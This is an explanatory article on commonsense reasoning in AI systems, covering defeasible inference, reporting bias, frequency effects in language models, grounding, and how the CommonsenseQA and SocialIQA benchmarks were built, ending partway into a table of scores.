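# Commonsense reasoning in AI systems: what is still missing and how benchmarks try to measure it

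## What is commonsense reasoning?

Commonsense reasoning is the use of everyday knowledge to draw conclusions about a situation, including conclusions that nobody has stated. People do it all the time and rarely notice. Slides for a language-processing course at MIT illustrate it with a headline: "Stevie Wonder announces he'll be having kidney surgery during London concert." Grammatically, this could mean that the surgery will take place on stage. Readers understand that he made the announcement during the concert, because they know that patients are unconscious during kidney surgery and cannot perform. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been trying to get computers to reason this way since the late 1950s.

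Commonsense reasoning uses commonsense knowledge to draw conclusions about a particular situation. This knowledge consists of facts about everyday objects, people and events that people expect nearly everyone to know and seldom state. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave examples such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat remarked that saying such things to another adult would probably confuse or insult them. Lenat, a computer scientist who spent four decades on the problem, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that common sense required tens of millions of unstated rules of thumb and the ability to make proper deductions from them.

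Neither boundary of this definition is sharp. One separates common sense from knowledge people look up. "Mountains are high" is common sense, while "Washington D.C. is the capital of the US" is what Do, Li and colleagues (2024) call referenced knowledge in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* They found that almost all earlier papers ignored the difference. They then checked possible criteria for telling the two apart against questions from two well-known tests. The criteria that worked best were whether a person could learn the fact from their own experience and whether it rests on shared belief alone.

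The boundary between knowledge and reasoning is also blurry. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) gives the example of Gary, who stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches. Inferring that Gary wants a fire depends on remembering what people do with kindling, and inferences that people make often enough become memories. Choi concludes that knowledge and reasoning lie on a continuum. This complicates test design, because a right answer may come from reasoning or from having seen the same conclusion many times before.

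### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

If someone mentions that the milk has been in the fridge for a month, most listeners conclude that it has probably gone off. This is an implicit inference, which means working out something that a text requires or suggests but does not state. To make it, the listener has to supply missing facts, such as that fresh milk spoils, that cold slows the spoiling without stopping it, and that a month is too long.

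The conclusion is also defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it even if it was reasonable to draw. If the carton turns out to hold unopened long-life milk, the milk is probably fine, and the listener should drop the conclusion.

In deduction, by contrast, new information never cancels a conclusion. If every carton in the fridge holds milk, and this carton is in the fridge, then this carton holds milk, even if we learn that it is long-life milk or that the fridge is broken. We can reject the conclusion only by denying one of the premises. Logicians call this property monotony. In symbols, if Σ ⊢ φ then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises Σ still follows after someone adds further premises Σ′. Everyday inference lacks this property, so logics designed to capture it are called "non-monotonic".

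Such logics need a way to settle conflicts between rules of thumb. One is the specificity principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains with penguins. Birds usually fly and penguins usually don't, and the penguin rule takes precedence because penguins are a kind of bird. In the same way, a rule about long-life milk overrides a rule about milk in general. Another way is to weigh the reliability of the sources, so that the label on the carton counts for more than a housemate's guess.

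Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that commonsense reasoning is almost always uncertain in this way, and that no theory came close to covering all its forms. Choi goes further and doubts that formal logic is the right model at all. People make everyday inferences to anticipate what is likely, so a reasoner that accepted only conclusions that are certain could infer very little about the milk.

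Language researchers have since turned defeasibility into a task. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. A reader may infer that they are having a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers weakens that inference. The system must label each update as strengthening or weakening an inference. *DERELAB* (2026) describes a harder version that reveals facts one at a time over a conversation. Each new fact may reinforce a conclusion, defeat it, reinstate it or make no difference. In the milk example, a long power cut would reinforce the first conclusion, the long-life label would defeat it, and learning that someone opened the carton three weeks ago would reinstate it. The colour of the fridge should make no difference. A system can therefore fail by keeping a defeated conclusion or by dropping a conclusion for no reason.

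### Physical, social and temporal common sense

Researchers commonly divide commonsense reasoning by subject. *Introductory Tutorial* (Sap, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020), a guide for language researchers, covers three domains. Physical common sense concerns objects and materials. For example, a driver in a downpour leaves more room to brake because rain makes roads slippery. Social common sense concerns what people feel, want and are likely to do. Someone who bumps into a stranger on a train can expect the stranger to be annoyed, and so apologises. Temporal common sense concerns how long things take and in what order they happen. People use it when they expect a colleague who has gone to make coffee to be back in minutes, but not one who has gone on parental leave.

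Progress on the three has been uneven. Davis and Marcus regarded reasoning about explicit times as largely solved by 2015. For example, if Mozart was born earlier than Beethoven and died younger, a program can deduce that Mozart died first. If b is year of birth and d is year of death, then b(M) < b(B) and d(M) − b(M) < d(B) − b(B), and adding these inequalities gives d(M) < d(B). Extracting the times from ordinary prose, which often leaves them out, was much harder. On the social side, Davis and Marcus knew of no workable way to model something as ordinary as a teacher thinking about what the students have failed to understand.

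### From logic to text

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what anyone tells it. He first proposed such a program, the advice taker, in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960). He presented the proposal at a conference in December 1958, though histories usually date it to 1959.

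McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. A person sits at a desk at home, the car is also at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. McCarthy wrote these facts as logical formulas, added that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and added a rule that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. From sixteen such premises, the program was to deduce a plan (walk to the car, drive to the airport) and begin to carry it out. McCarthy had not yet written the program. In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means "near", the rule about "at" eventually puts everything near everything else.

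In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a deeper difficulty, the frame problem. Logical formulas that state what an action changes do not imply that everything else stays the same. If the formulas state only that painting a box changes its colour and moving it changes its position, they leave open the possibility that moving the box also changes its colour. Ruling out every such side effect for M actions and N properties takes almost M × N more formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical problem as more or less solved, but philosophers still debate the wider problem of how a reasoner can identify what is relevant without first considering everything that is not.

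Lenat's Cyc project began in 1984 with a plan to encode by hand 400 encyclopedia articles and everything a reader would need to know to understand them. Lenat thought this was necessary because a program could not learn from text without understanding it, and could not understand it without common sense. For example, suppose Mary pours water into a kettle and, when the kettle whistles, pours it into a teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a program translating this into Japanese has to know that kettles heat water. By 1995 the team had put 100 person-years into the project and entered about a million axioms. Each held only by default and within a context, since the rule about noses and hearts, for instance, fails during heart surgery. The team at first gave every axiom a numerical certainty, but the numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them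 up, so the team had the system weigh arguments for and against a conclusion instead.

It is hard to establish how much common sense Cyc acquired. Davis and Marcus complained that after thirty years nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay written as the project's obituary, reports that 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years produced 30 million rules but no evidence of general intelligence. In Cyc's favour, Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) points out that anyone can audit each step of an argument built from explicit rules, and proposes combining a rule-based system with a language model. Few outsiders adopted Cyc, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that its closed, proprietary nature may be one reason.

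Researchers moved towards text instead. They stored everyday facts as short phrases of ordinary language in large collections such as ConceptNet and ATOMIC, then turned to neural networks that learn from raw text. Choi argues that logic does not scale because someone must supply all the variables and rules in advance, which nobody can do, whereas ordinary language can already describe almost any situation. Text is also incomplete, because writers tend to leave out what every reader knows (reporting bias).

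### How a language model produces an answer

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The milk had been in the fridge for a month and smelled", a good model gives "sour" a high probability and "delicious" a low one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over an enormous quantity of text, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Any common sense the model has is a by-product of learning to predict the next token, because no step in this procedure deals specifically with facts such as milk going bad.

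A model that has had only this training continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. In instruction training, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, and often on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, until answering becomes the most likely continuation. In the next stage, reasoning training, developers set problems whose answers they can check, let the model write out intermediate steps, and reinforce the attempts that end correctly. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out steps before it answers. The steps help because the model's next prediction depends on the text so far, including those steps. For example, the model might write that fresh milk keeps for a week or two, then write that the question never specified fresh milk, which can change its answer. But the reward usually depends on the final answer,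 so a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps were sound.

### What a benchmark measures

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to, but in 2015 Davis and Marcus could find essentially no benchmark for common sense. Several more benchmarks have appeared since, partly because, as Sap and colleagues note, many ordinary language tasks turned out to need hardly any common sense.

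A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, each with a gold label, the answer counted as correct. An item might describe the month-old milk and offer the answers "drink it", "smell it first" and "water the plants with it", with "smell it first" as the gold label. The score is usually the percentage of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label.

That percentage means little without the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. The human baseline is the score that a sample of people gets on the same questions. It is seldom 100%, because people make mistakes, some questions are ambiguous and some gold labels are wrong. If a model scores 60% where people score 90%, it has covered 10 of the 40 points between chance and the human baseline when questions have two options,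 and 40 of 70 when they have five.

Tests also differ in whether the model chooses an answer or writes one. In a discriminative test, the model is given several answers, and either it names one or the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to each, so scoring is automatic. In a generative test, the model writes its own answer. Guessing rarely works, but many different answers can be good, so someone has to decide which ones count. Choi regards generative tests as closer to human thought, since people who see one figure chasing another down a tunnel do not first list other interpretations and reject them. Discriminative tests also help the model by including the sensible answer among the options.

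By late 2026 the best models had passed many of the older tests but still failed some questions that people find easy. Marcus takes the position in his title, *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*. Whether that is true of the best current models depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

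## Why is common sense hard to learn from text?

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why common sense is hard to learn from text. First, writers leave out what is obvious. For example, people seldom write that milk goes off. Second, models do better when the right answer is a common string of words. Third, text contains only words, so a model trained on it can read about milk but has never seen, smelled or handled it.

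### Writers leave out the obvious

Programs that extract facts from text usually treat frequent claims as more likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) showed how badly this works for everyday facts. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Read as real-world frequencies, these counts would mean that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. The web text also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

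Gordon and Van Durme called this gap between text and reality reporting bias. Suppose an event e happens W(e) times, and each time there is a chance R(e) that someone writes about it. The number of mentions is then about W(e) × R(e). For breathing, W is enormous and R is almost zero, while for murder W is small and R is high. Counting mentions estimates only this product, not W(e) itself. More text makes the estimate more precise but does not by itself correct the bias.

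People rarely report obvious events because of how they communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a "maxim of quantity", under which speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who reports that John entered the room does not add that he was breathing. Gordon and Van Durme added that people also try to be interesting, which makes them more likely to report murders and plane crashes. Some knowledge may almost never be written down because people learn it by handling things before they can talk, such as that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can grab something out of reach. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of colour in text and in language models, similarly reports that writers attach colour words less often to things that have one typical colour than to things that come in many.

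Neural networks do more than count, though, and text indirectly reflects what people take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested mining such sentences, and a model that learns to predict them well has to learn some of the expectations behind them.

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested whether language models can correct for the gap between how often text mentions events and how often they happen. Shwartz and Choi had three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, fill in sentences such as "The person is ___". They then compared the scores for each verb with published US statistics on how often people do these things in a lifetime, using a measure of distance that is zero when two distributions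 match. Raw word counts were 2.94 from the real frequencies, RoBERTa was 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 were both 3.77, so all three models did worse than simple counting. The models estimated blinking and eating fairly well but exaggerated dying even beyond its share of the text. Shwartz and Choi suspected that BERT's error came from Wikipedia, part of its training text, which has many biographies of dead people.

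The models were also inconsistent at predicting consequences. Given the prompt "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," the largest GPT-2 produced a gush of water under one setting and a spray of the man's blood under another. On a test that asks which of two causes or effects is more plausible, the best model scored 61%, while always picking the more common answer position would score 55%. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models had partly overcome reporting bias, since they had learned trivial facts that writers seldom state, but overestimated the likelihood of rare and newsworthy events.

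*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) examined how models judge the plausibility of events. Models almost always rated an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher, as less probable than a possible one, but they were less consistent at rating unlikely events below likely ones. Impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so their low frequency is a good guide. Frequency is a less reliable guide for unlikely events, because people do write about them, often because they are unlikely.

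#### Does more text fix it?

The best reply to the argument from reporting bias is that larger models have overcome some of the bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had found that small models amplified the bias, but PaLM and GPT-3, very large for the time, came much closer to human judgements despite having trained only on text. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to biases caused by which words appear next to each other. "Green banana" may be a more common phrase than "yellow banana", but a large model can also learn about bananas from recipes, stories and advice on ripening.

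*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found a case where scale did not help. The paper studied image captions, which models use to learn how words relate to pictures. People caption a photo "at the game today!" without mentioning that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, actually described where one thing was in relation to another, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

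They then tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with training sets of between 80 million and 2 billion images. Scaling up did not improve judgements about spatial position, or about whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. On the before-or-after task, the CLIP models with individually reported results scored between 52% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. More data did improve counting, but so slowly that matching human performance would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing.

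Caption writers mention negation and time order far more often when they are asked to. Under standard instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 said what came before or after. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked for such information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. They also trained an existing model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%, so most of this small gain came from the content of the data.

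The results on colour and on captions are compatible. A black shoe and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from a few objects and apply it to the rest. The moment before a football match looks nothing like the moment before an exam, so a model learns little about one from examples of the other. The scaling result also comes from CLIP models alone. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that has long been superseded, scored 97.6% on spatial position and 97% on before and after, but only 64.7% on negation, where people scored 100%. OpenAI has not published what data it used, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of this came from scale and how much from deliberately collected data.

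### Probable answers come more easily

Frequency in text affects not only what a model takes to be true but also how well it does tasks in which frequency should make no difference. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested GPT-4 and four other models on tasks with exactly one correct answer. One was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the procedure is the same. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

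Performance also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's game that rearranges the letters of words, and 23% into a rare version that is no more complex.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the right message and 0 for every other message, so the second factor should have no influence. But a model that decodes imperfectly gives some weight to wrong messages too. Suppose its decoding favours the correct but odd message by 20 to 1 over a message that differs by one word, and the wrong message is 100 times more common in English. The model then favours the wrong message by 5 to 1. The less certain the model is about the procedure, the more the result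 depends on how familiar the answer is.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable cases were harder for models than probable ones, not that models could not do these tasks. They asked for answers directly, without prompting the models to work through steps. Reasoning models do work through steps, so testing them is the natural way to see whether the effect persists.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on an early version of o1. It did much better than the older models overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. The effect of how common a task was had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words (a rare task) almost as accurately as from the first letters. This was partly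 because the tasks were too easy for o1. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens on the rare kind of acronym, despite nearly identical accuracy. Stronger models may therefore need more tokens for rare tasks even when they don't make more errors on them.

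Tests from 2026 agree that the effect persists and that context can override it:

- *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), a test of restoring scrambled expressions, covers Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Models restored 36.8% of common expressions in simplified Chinese and 14.7% of rare ones. In Korean the figures were 10.8% and 2.4%. Frequency was not the whole explanation, because how the expression had been scrambled also mattered.
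- *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), a study of the words "may" and "must", takes advantage of the fact that both are ambiguous. "She must be home" can be a deduction or an order. In general English "may" usually expresses possibility and "must" usually expresses obligation, and models that predict the next word leaned towards these common readings. They did so only when the sentence lacked the context to settle the matter.
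- Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, changed only the numbers in a simple puzzle about brothers and sisters. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied strongly between versions of equal difficulty.

None of these tasks is commonsense reasoning in itself, but the effect should matter for it. Everyday situations are mostly typical, so the probable answer is usually right. Month-old milk usually is sour, for example. Exceptions are harder. The right answer about the carton of long-life milk seldom follows the words "in the fridge for a month", so a model biased towards common text will tend to keep a conclusion it should drop. The study of "may" and "must" gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that clear context can outweigh frequency. However, the fact that defeats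 the usual conclusion is often only implicit in the question, which leaves less context to outweigh frequency.

### Can words alone teach what they mean?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model could not learn meaning from text alone, even if no sentences were missing or misleading. They defined meaning as a relation between the forms of a language, which are its marks or sounds, and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey. A model trained only on text sees only forms, so they concluded that it cannot learn this relation.

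Bender and Koller illustrated the problem with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without seeing what the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are and no earlier message had solved this problem.

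One argument is that a model trained only on text cannot learn common sense because it sees words but never the things they refer to. Many critics accept that text does not contain those things, but deny that this settles whether a model can learn about them. People write about a world that has regularities, and those regularities constrain what they write, so a model that predicts text well may have to represent some of them.

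*What Should Embeddings Embed?*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, gives a more exact version of this reply. It shows that in a model that predicts the next token, the embeddings (the lists of numbers with which the model represents text internally) correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the text so far that keep everything useful for predicting what comes next. For a run of tosses of a biased coin, the numbers of heads and tails are such a summary, and they also reveal the bias, which no single toss shows. By analogy, knowing whether the water in a story is hot helps predict the next sentence about the kettle, so a model that predicts well may also represent the water's temperature. The analogy is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues worked with cases where they could identify the right summary mathematically, and no one can do this for a story about a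 kettle.

*Event knowledge in large language models* cites research on blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals. Those beliefs match the inadequate information about colour in sighted people's speech. This suggests that language transmits some knowledge of things a person has never perceived, but that gaps in what people say lead to gaps in that knowledge. This research is not a clean test of Bender and Koller's claim, because blind people have other senses and live among the things they talk about.

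#### Adding images and video

The other reply is that the argument applies to fewer and fewer systems, because the leading models now train on images and video as well as text. Models trained on images do know more about how things look. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) compared models with and without image training on colour, shape, material, size and which objects appear together. Those with image training came closer to the real distributions, but reporting bias still affected them, and making them bigger did not help.

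Pictures only partly solve the problem, because most of the images come with captions that people wrote, and Kamath and colleagues' results show that the captions omit much of what a viewer would find obvious. A model can also apply a correct expectation at the wrong time. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of work on images and everyday knowledge, warns that commonsense expectations can reduce accuracy when they conflict with what an image shows. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) still list grounding in physical experience among models' weaknesses.

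It is hard to find a failure that only a lack of grounding would explain. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme tested whether models share people's unspoken assumptions about ordinary things. As Shwartz and Choi summarise the results, models did better on what things are and what they are for than on how they look, sound or feel. Bender and Koller would expect this of a system that has only read about the world. But people also write less about how familiar things look, so reporting bias predicts the same result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test models on facts that people cannot easily perceive and seldom write down, or on facts that people perceive constantly and do write down. If lack of grounding is the obstacle, models should still do poorly on the second kind. The large text-only models' success with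 typical colours is some evidence against this, since colour is a perceptual property.

### Teaching a model what people leave unsaid

If the main trouble is that nobody writes the obvious down, one remedy is to pay people to write it down. In 2019, Bosselut and colleagues built a model called COMET by taking GPT, already trained on ordinary text, and training it further on facts from ConceptNet and everyday inferences that crowd workers had written for ATOMIC. Each training example gave the model an event and a type of question and asked for the answer. For the event "X makes Y a cup of coffee" and a question about how Y feels, the right answer might be "grateful". The model could then answer questions about events that were not in the collection.

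Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of COMET's first answers for ATOMIC-style inferences and up to 91.7% for ConceptNet-style facts. This is good evidence that a language model can state knowledge that people usually leave unsaid, once it has been trained to. Bosselut and colleagues also trained a model of the same design on the same examples, but without the earlier training on ordinary text, and judges rated it clearly lower. So some of the knowledge came from ordinary text rather than from the crowd workers' inferences, and training on those inferences probably helped the model to express it.

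More than a fifth of COMET's ATOMIC-style answers were unacceptable, and it drew each inference from a short event without the surrounding story that might contradict it. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless say that collections like ATOMIC have overcome reporting bias in text, and they consider their own instructions to caption writers the equivalent for images. Their claim seems too strong for common sense as a whole, given COMET's errors, but the general approach works. Instruction training probably has a similar effect on current chatbots, because the people who write example answers often explain things they would never bother to tell another adult.

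### Not knowing a fact and not using it

A model can fail a commonsense question because it lacks the relevant fact or because it has the fact and does not apply it. Asking about the fact separately shows which. For example, a model might answer that month-old fresh milk is fine to drink. If it also answers that fresh milk keeps for months, it lacks the fact. If it correctly answers that fresh milk keeps for a week or two, it has the fact but did not apply it.

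If reporting bias is the cause, the main effect should be that models don't know certain facts. They should answer even direct questions wrongly, especially about how often ordinary things happen, and make fewer errors when people write the missing facts down. The results for GPT-2 and its contemporaries fit this explanation, as do the caption results. If a lack of grounding is the cause, models should also be missing knowledge, mainly about physical situations that nobody has described, and training on images should help while more text should not. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker because much of it fits reporting bias equally well.

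Sensitivity to frequency predicts the other kind of failure, in which a model answers the direct question correctly but still gives the usual answer in an unusual case. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away may say "walk", the usual advice for such a short distance, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which fail such questions can often state the relevant fact when asked about it directly. Frequency may not be the only reason, since irrelevant details in the question can also distract a model. But a benchmark that asks only for everyday facts cannot detect this kind of failure.

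## How do CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA test common sense?

CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA are two of the most widely used multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each, paid online crowd workers turned entries from a large database of everyday knowledge into questions. CommonsenseQA used ConceptNet, which mostly records facts about things, and SocialIQA used ATOMIC, which records what tends to come before and after people's actions.

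### From ConceptNet to CommonsenseQA

ConceptNet is a graph whose points are words and short phrases, connected by links that are each labeled with a relation. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents each link as a triple, such as (dog, HasA, tail) for "a dog has a tail". Other relations include UsedFor, PartOf, Causes and AtLocation. This version had 36 core relations and more than 21 million links. Most of the links came from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, but the public contributed many of the everyday facts through the Open Mind Common Sense project and online games that got players to state common knowledge.

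If a question is made directly from a triple, such as "What might you find at a river?" with the answer "waterfall", a model could get it right simply because the two words often appear together. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) aims to prevent this by building each group of questions around three answers that are all related to the same thing.

CommonsenseQA first discarded ConceptNet triples with vague relations, such as RelatedTo, and triples containing phrases of more than four words. About 236,000 triples and 22 relations remained. It then looked for sets of three triples that shared a source concept and a relation. In one set, the source "river" is linked by AtLocation to the targets "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A worker saw the source and targets and wrote one question for each target. Each question had to mention the source and have only one correct answer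 among the three targets. Since all three go with rivers, the worker had to add some detail that told them apart. The instructions also ruled out obvious hints, such as using the word "open" when the answer was "door".

The worker then added two more distractors to each question, for a total of five options. One came from ConceptNet and had the same relation to the source concept, and the worker made up the other.

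The question for "waterfall" is where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The options are "waterfall", "bridge", "valley", "pebble" and "mountain". Answering it requires at least two facts that the question leaves out. An upright cup catches only water that comes from above, and on a sunny day that water is not rain. So the river itself has to be falling. From a bridge the water is below you, and in a valley it runs along the ground. "Mountain" is more tempting because mountains often have waterfalls, but most places on a mountain would leave the cup empty.

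The other two questions in the set vary in quality. The answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is fairly clearly "bridge". The third question describes someone crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body, and its gold label, "valley", is hard to justify.

Two other workers checked each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept it if at least one of them chose the gold label. This is a low bar, because two people guessing at random among five options would let 36% of questions through. Workers wrote 16,242 questions, and the dataset described in the paper includes 12,247 of them. The version that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) released has 12,102. Ten of the 122 question writers produced more than 85% of the questions, so the test also reflects the habits of a small group.

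Almost half of the CommonsenseQA questions (47%) came from the AtLocation relation. The workers never saw the relation's name, and they often wrote questions about something other than location. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from AtLocation but is about social convention. Talmor and colleagues labeled 100 questions with the kinds of knowledge a person would use to answer them. Spatial knowledge came up in 41, cause and effect in 23 and social convention in 15. The average question needed 1.75 kinds.

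#### What made the questions hard

Talmor and colleagues tested how much the distractors mattered by replacing the difficult ones with random phrases from ConceptNet. The accuracy of BERT-large, the strongest model they tested, rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. The model could usually identify the one phrase related to the question, but it had trouble choosing among several related phrases.

In a sample of 100 CommonsenseQA questions, BERT-large scored 77.7% where surface clues pointed to the answer, but 23.8% where the answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met only one. An example of the second kind is "What can you use to store a book while traveling?" A suitcase meets both conditions, while the Library of Congress stores books but is no use to a traveler.

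Searching the web did not help much either. Talmor and colleagues gave one model 500 Google snippets for each question, and it scored 32.0%. We would expect a low score if reporting bias were a problem, since few web pages explain how to catch water in a cup. But the score is weak evidence of reporting bias, because the model lacked BERT-large's extensive earlier training on text and would probably have done worse than BERT-large anyway.

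### From ATOMIC to SocialIQA

ATOMIC is a store of if-then inferences about events. To build it, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected about 24,000 short event descriptions from stories, books and other sources, and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". They asked crowd workers what was likely to be true before and after each event. They did this instead of extracting the inferences from text because of reporting bias.

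ATOMIC sorts inferences about an event into nine types. Six concern PersonX, the person who acts: the motive, what X has to do first, how X feels, what X wants next, what happens to X, and what X is like. The other three cover how other people feel, what they want, and what happens to them. For the event "PersonX calls the police", crowdworkers wrote that X probably wants to report a crime, needs to dial 911 first, and will want to explain everything to the police. X may start to panic, and comes across as responsible. Other people will feel worried and want to send officers.

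The full collection has about 877,000 inferences. Each worker could give up to four answers of one type for an event, because several may be likely at once. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of it valid. All of these inferences are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. For example, someone who calls the police may only be returning a call about a lost wallet.

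*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) turned these events into a test. For example, a worker rewrote the event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" as a sentence in which Alex spilled food all over the floor. In the next task, a worker saw that sentence with a question generated from one of the nine types, such as what Alex will want to do next. The worker expanded the sentence into a context in which Alex had just prepared the food and the spill made a huge mess, then wrote two right answers and two wrong ones. "Mop up" was labeled the correct answer.

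#### Question-switching

Wrong answers that people write on purpose often differ in style from right answers. They may be more negative, for example, and a model can learn to spot this without considering the situation. Sap and colleagues therefore collected a second batch of wrong answers by a method they call question-switching. They showed workers the same context with a different question, asked for correct answers to it, and used those as wrong answers to the original question.

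In the spilled-food example, the switched question was what Alex needed to do beforehand. Workers answered that Alex had slippery hands or was getting ready to eat. Both are sensible answers to that question, and they are wrong only because the original question is about what happens afterwards. Sap and colleagues compared the emotional tone of the answers and found that the switched ones were closer to the right answers than the deliberately wrong ones were. Each finished question has one right answer and two wrong ones. The researchers chose the wrong ones from four candidates, avoiding any that the right answer might imply.

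The method did not remove every cue. When Sap and colleagues showed BERT-large only the three answers, without the context or question, it still scored 45.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

One published item shows how a distractor of this kind works. Remy gives her account to Skylar, a hotel concierge, to check in. What will Remy want to do next? The options are "lose her credit card", "arrive at a hotel" and "get the key from Skylar". The last is correct, but the context doesn't mention a key, so a reader has to know that hotels give guests one at check-in and that guests want it once the paperwork is done. Credit cards have some connection with checking in, but nobody wants to lose one. "Arrive at a hotel" would be a good answer if the question asked what Remy needed to do beforehand, but she has already done it.

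BERT-large chose "arrive at a hotel". Sap and colleagues found other timing errors, as well as cases where the model gave the wrong person's reaction. In another item, Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling. BERT-large answered that Alex would feel ashamed, which fits Aubrey much better. Sap and colleagues suspected that the model was mostly matching words that go together. "Ashamed" does go with losing, and the model had apparently not kept track of who lost.

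In SocialIQA, 29% of questions ask what someone will want to do next, 21% ask about feelings, 15% ask for a description of a person, and 12% ask for a motive. More than one option can be true in the description questions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "social_i_qa"* gives an item in which Sydney walks past a homeless woman asking for change, has no money to give her, and feels bad afterwards. The gold label for how to describe Sydney is "sympathetic", but one of the wrong options, "like a person who was unable to help", is also true of her. Five workers checked each item in the evaluation data, and Sap and colleagues kept only items on which a majority agreed. Later audits would need to test whether that makes the labels reliable.

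### Scores at release

The scores below are now mainly of historical interest, since later language models have far outperformed BERT-large.

| | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
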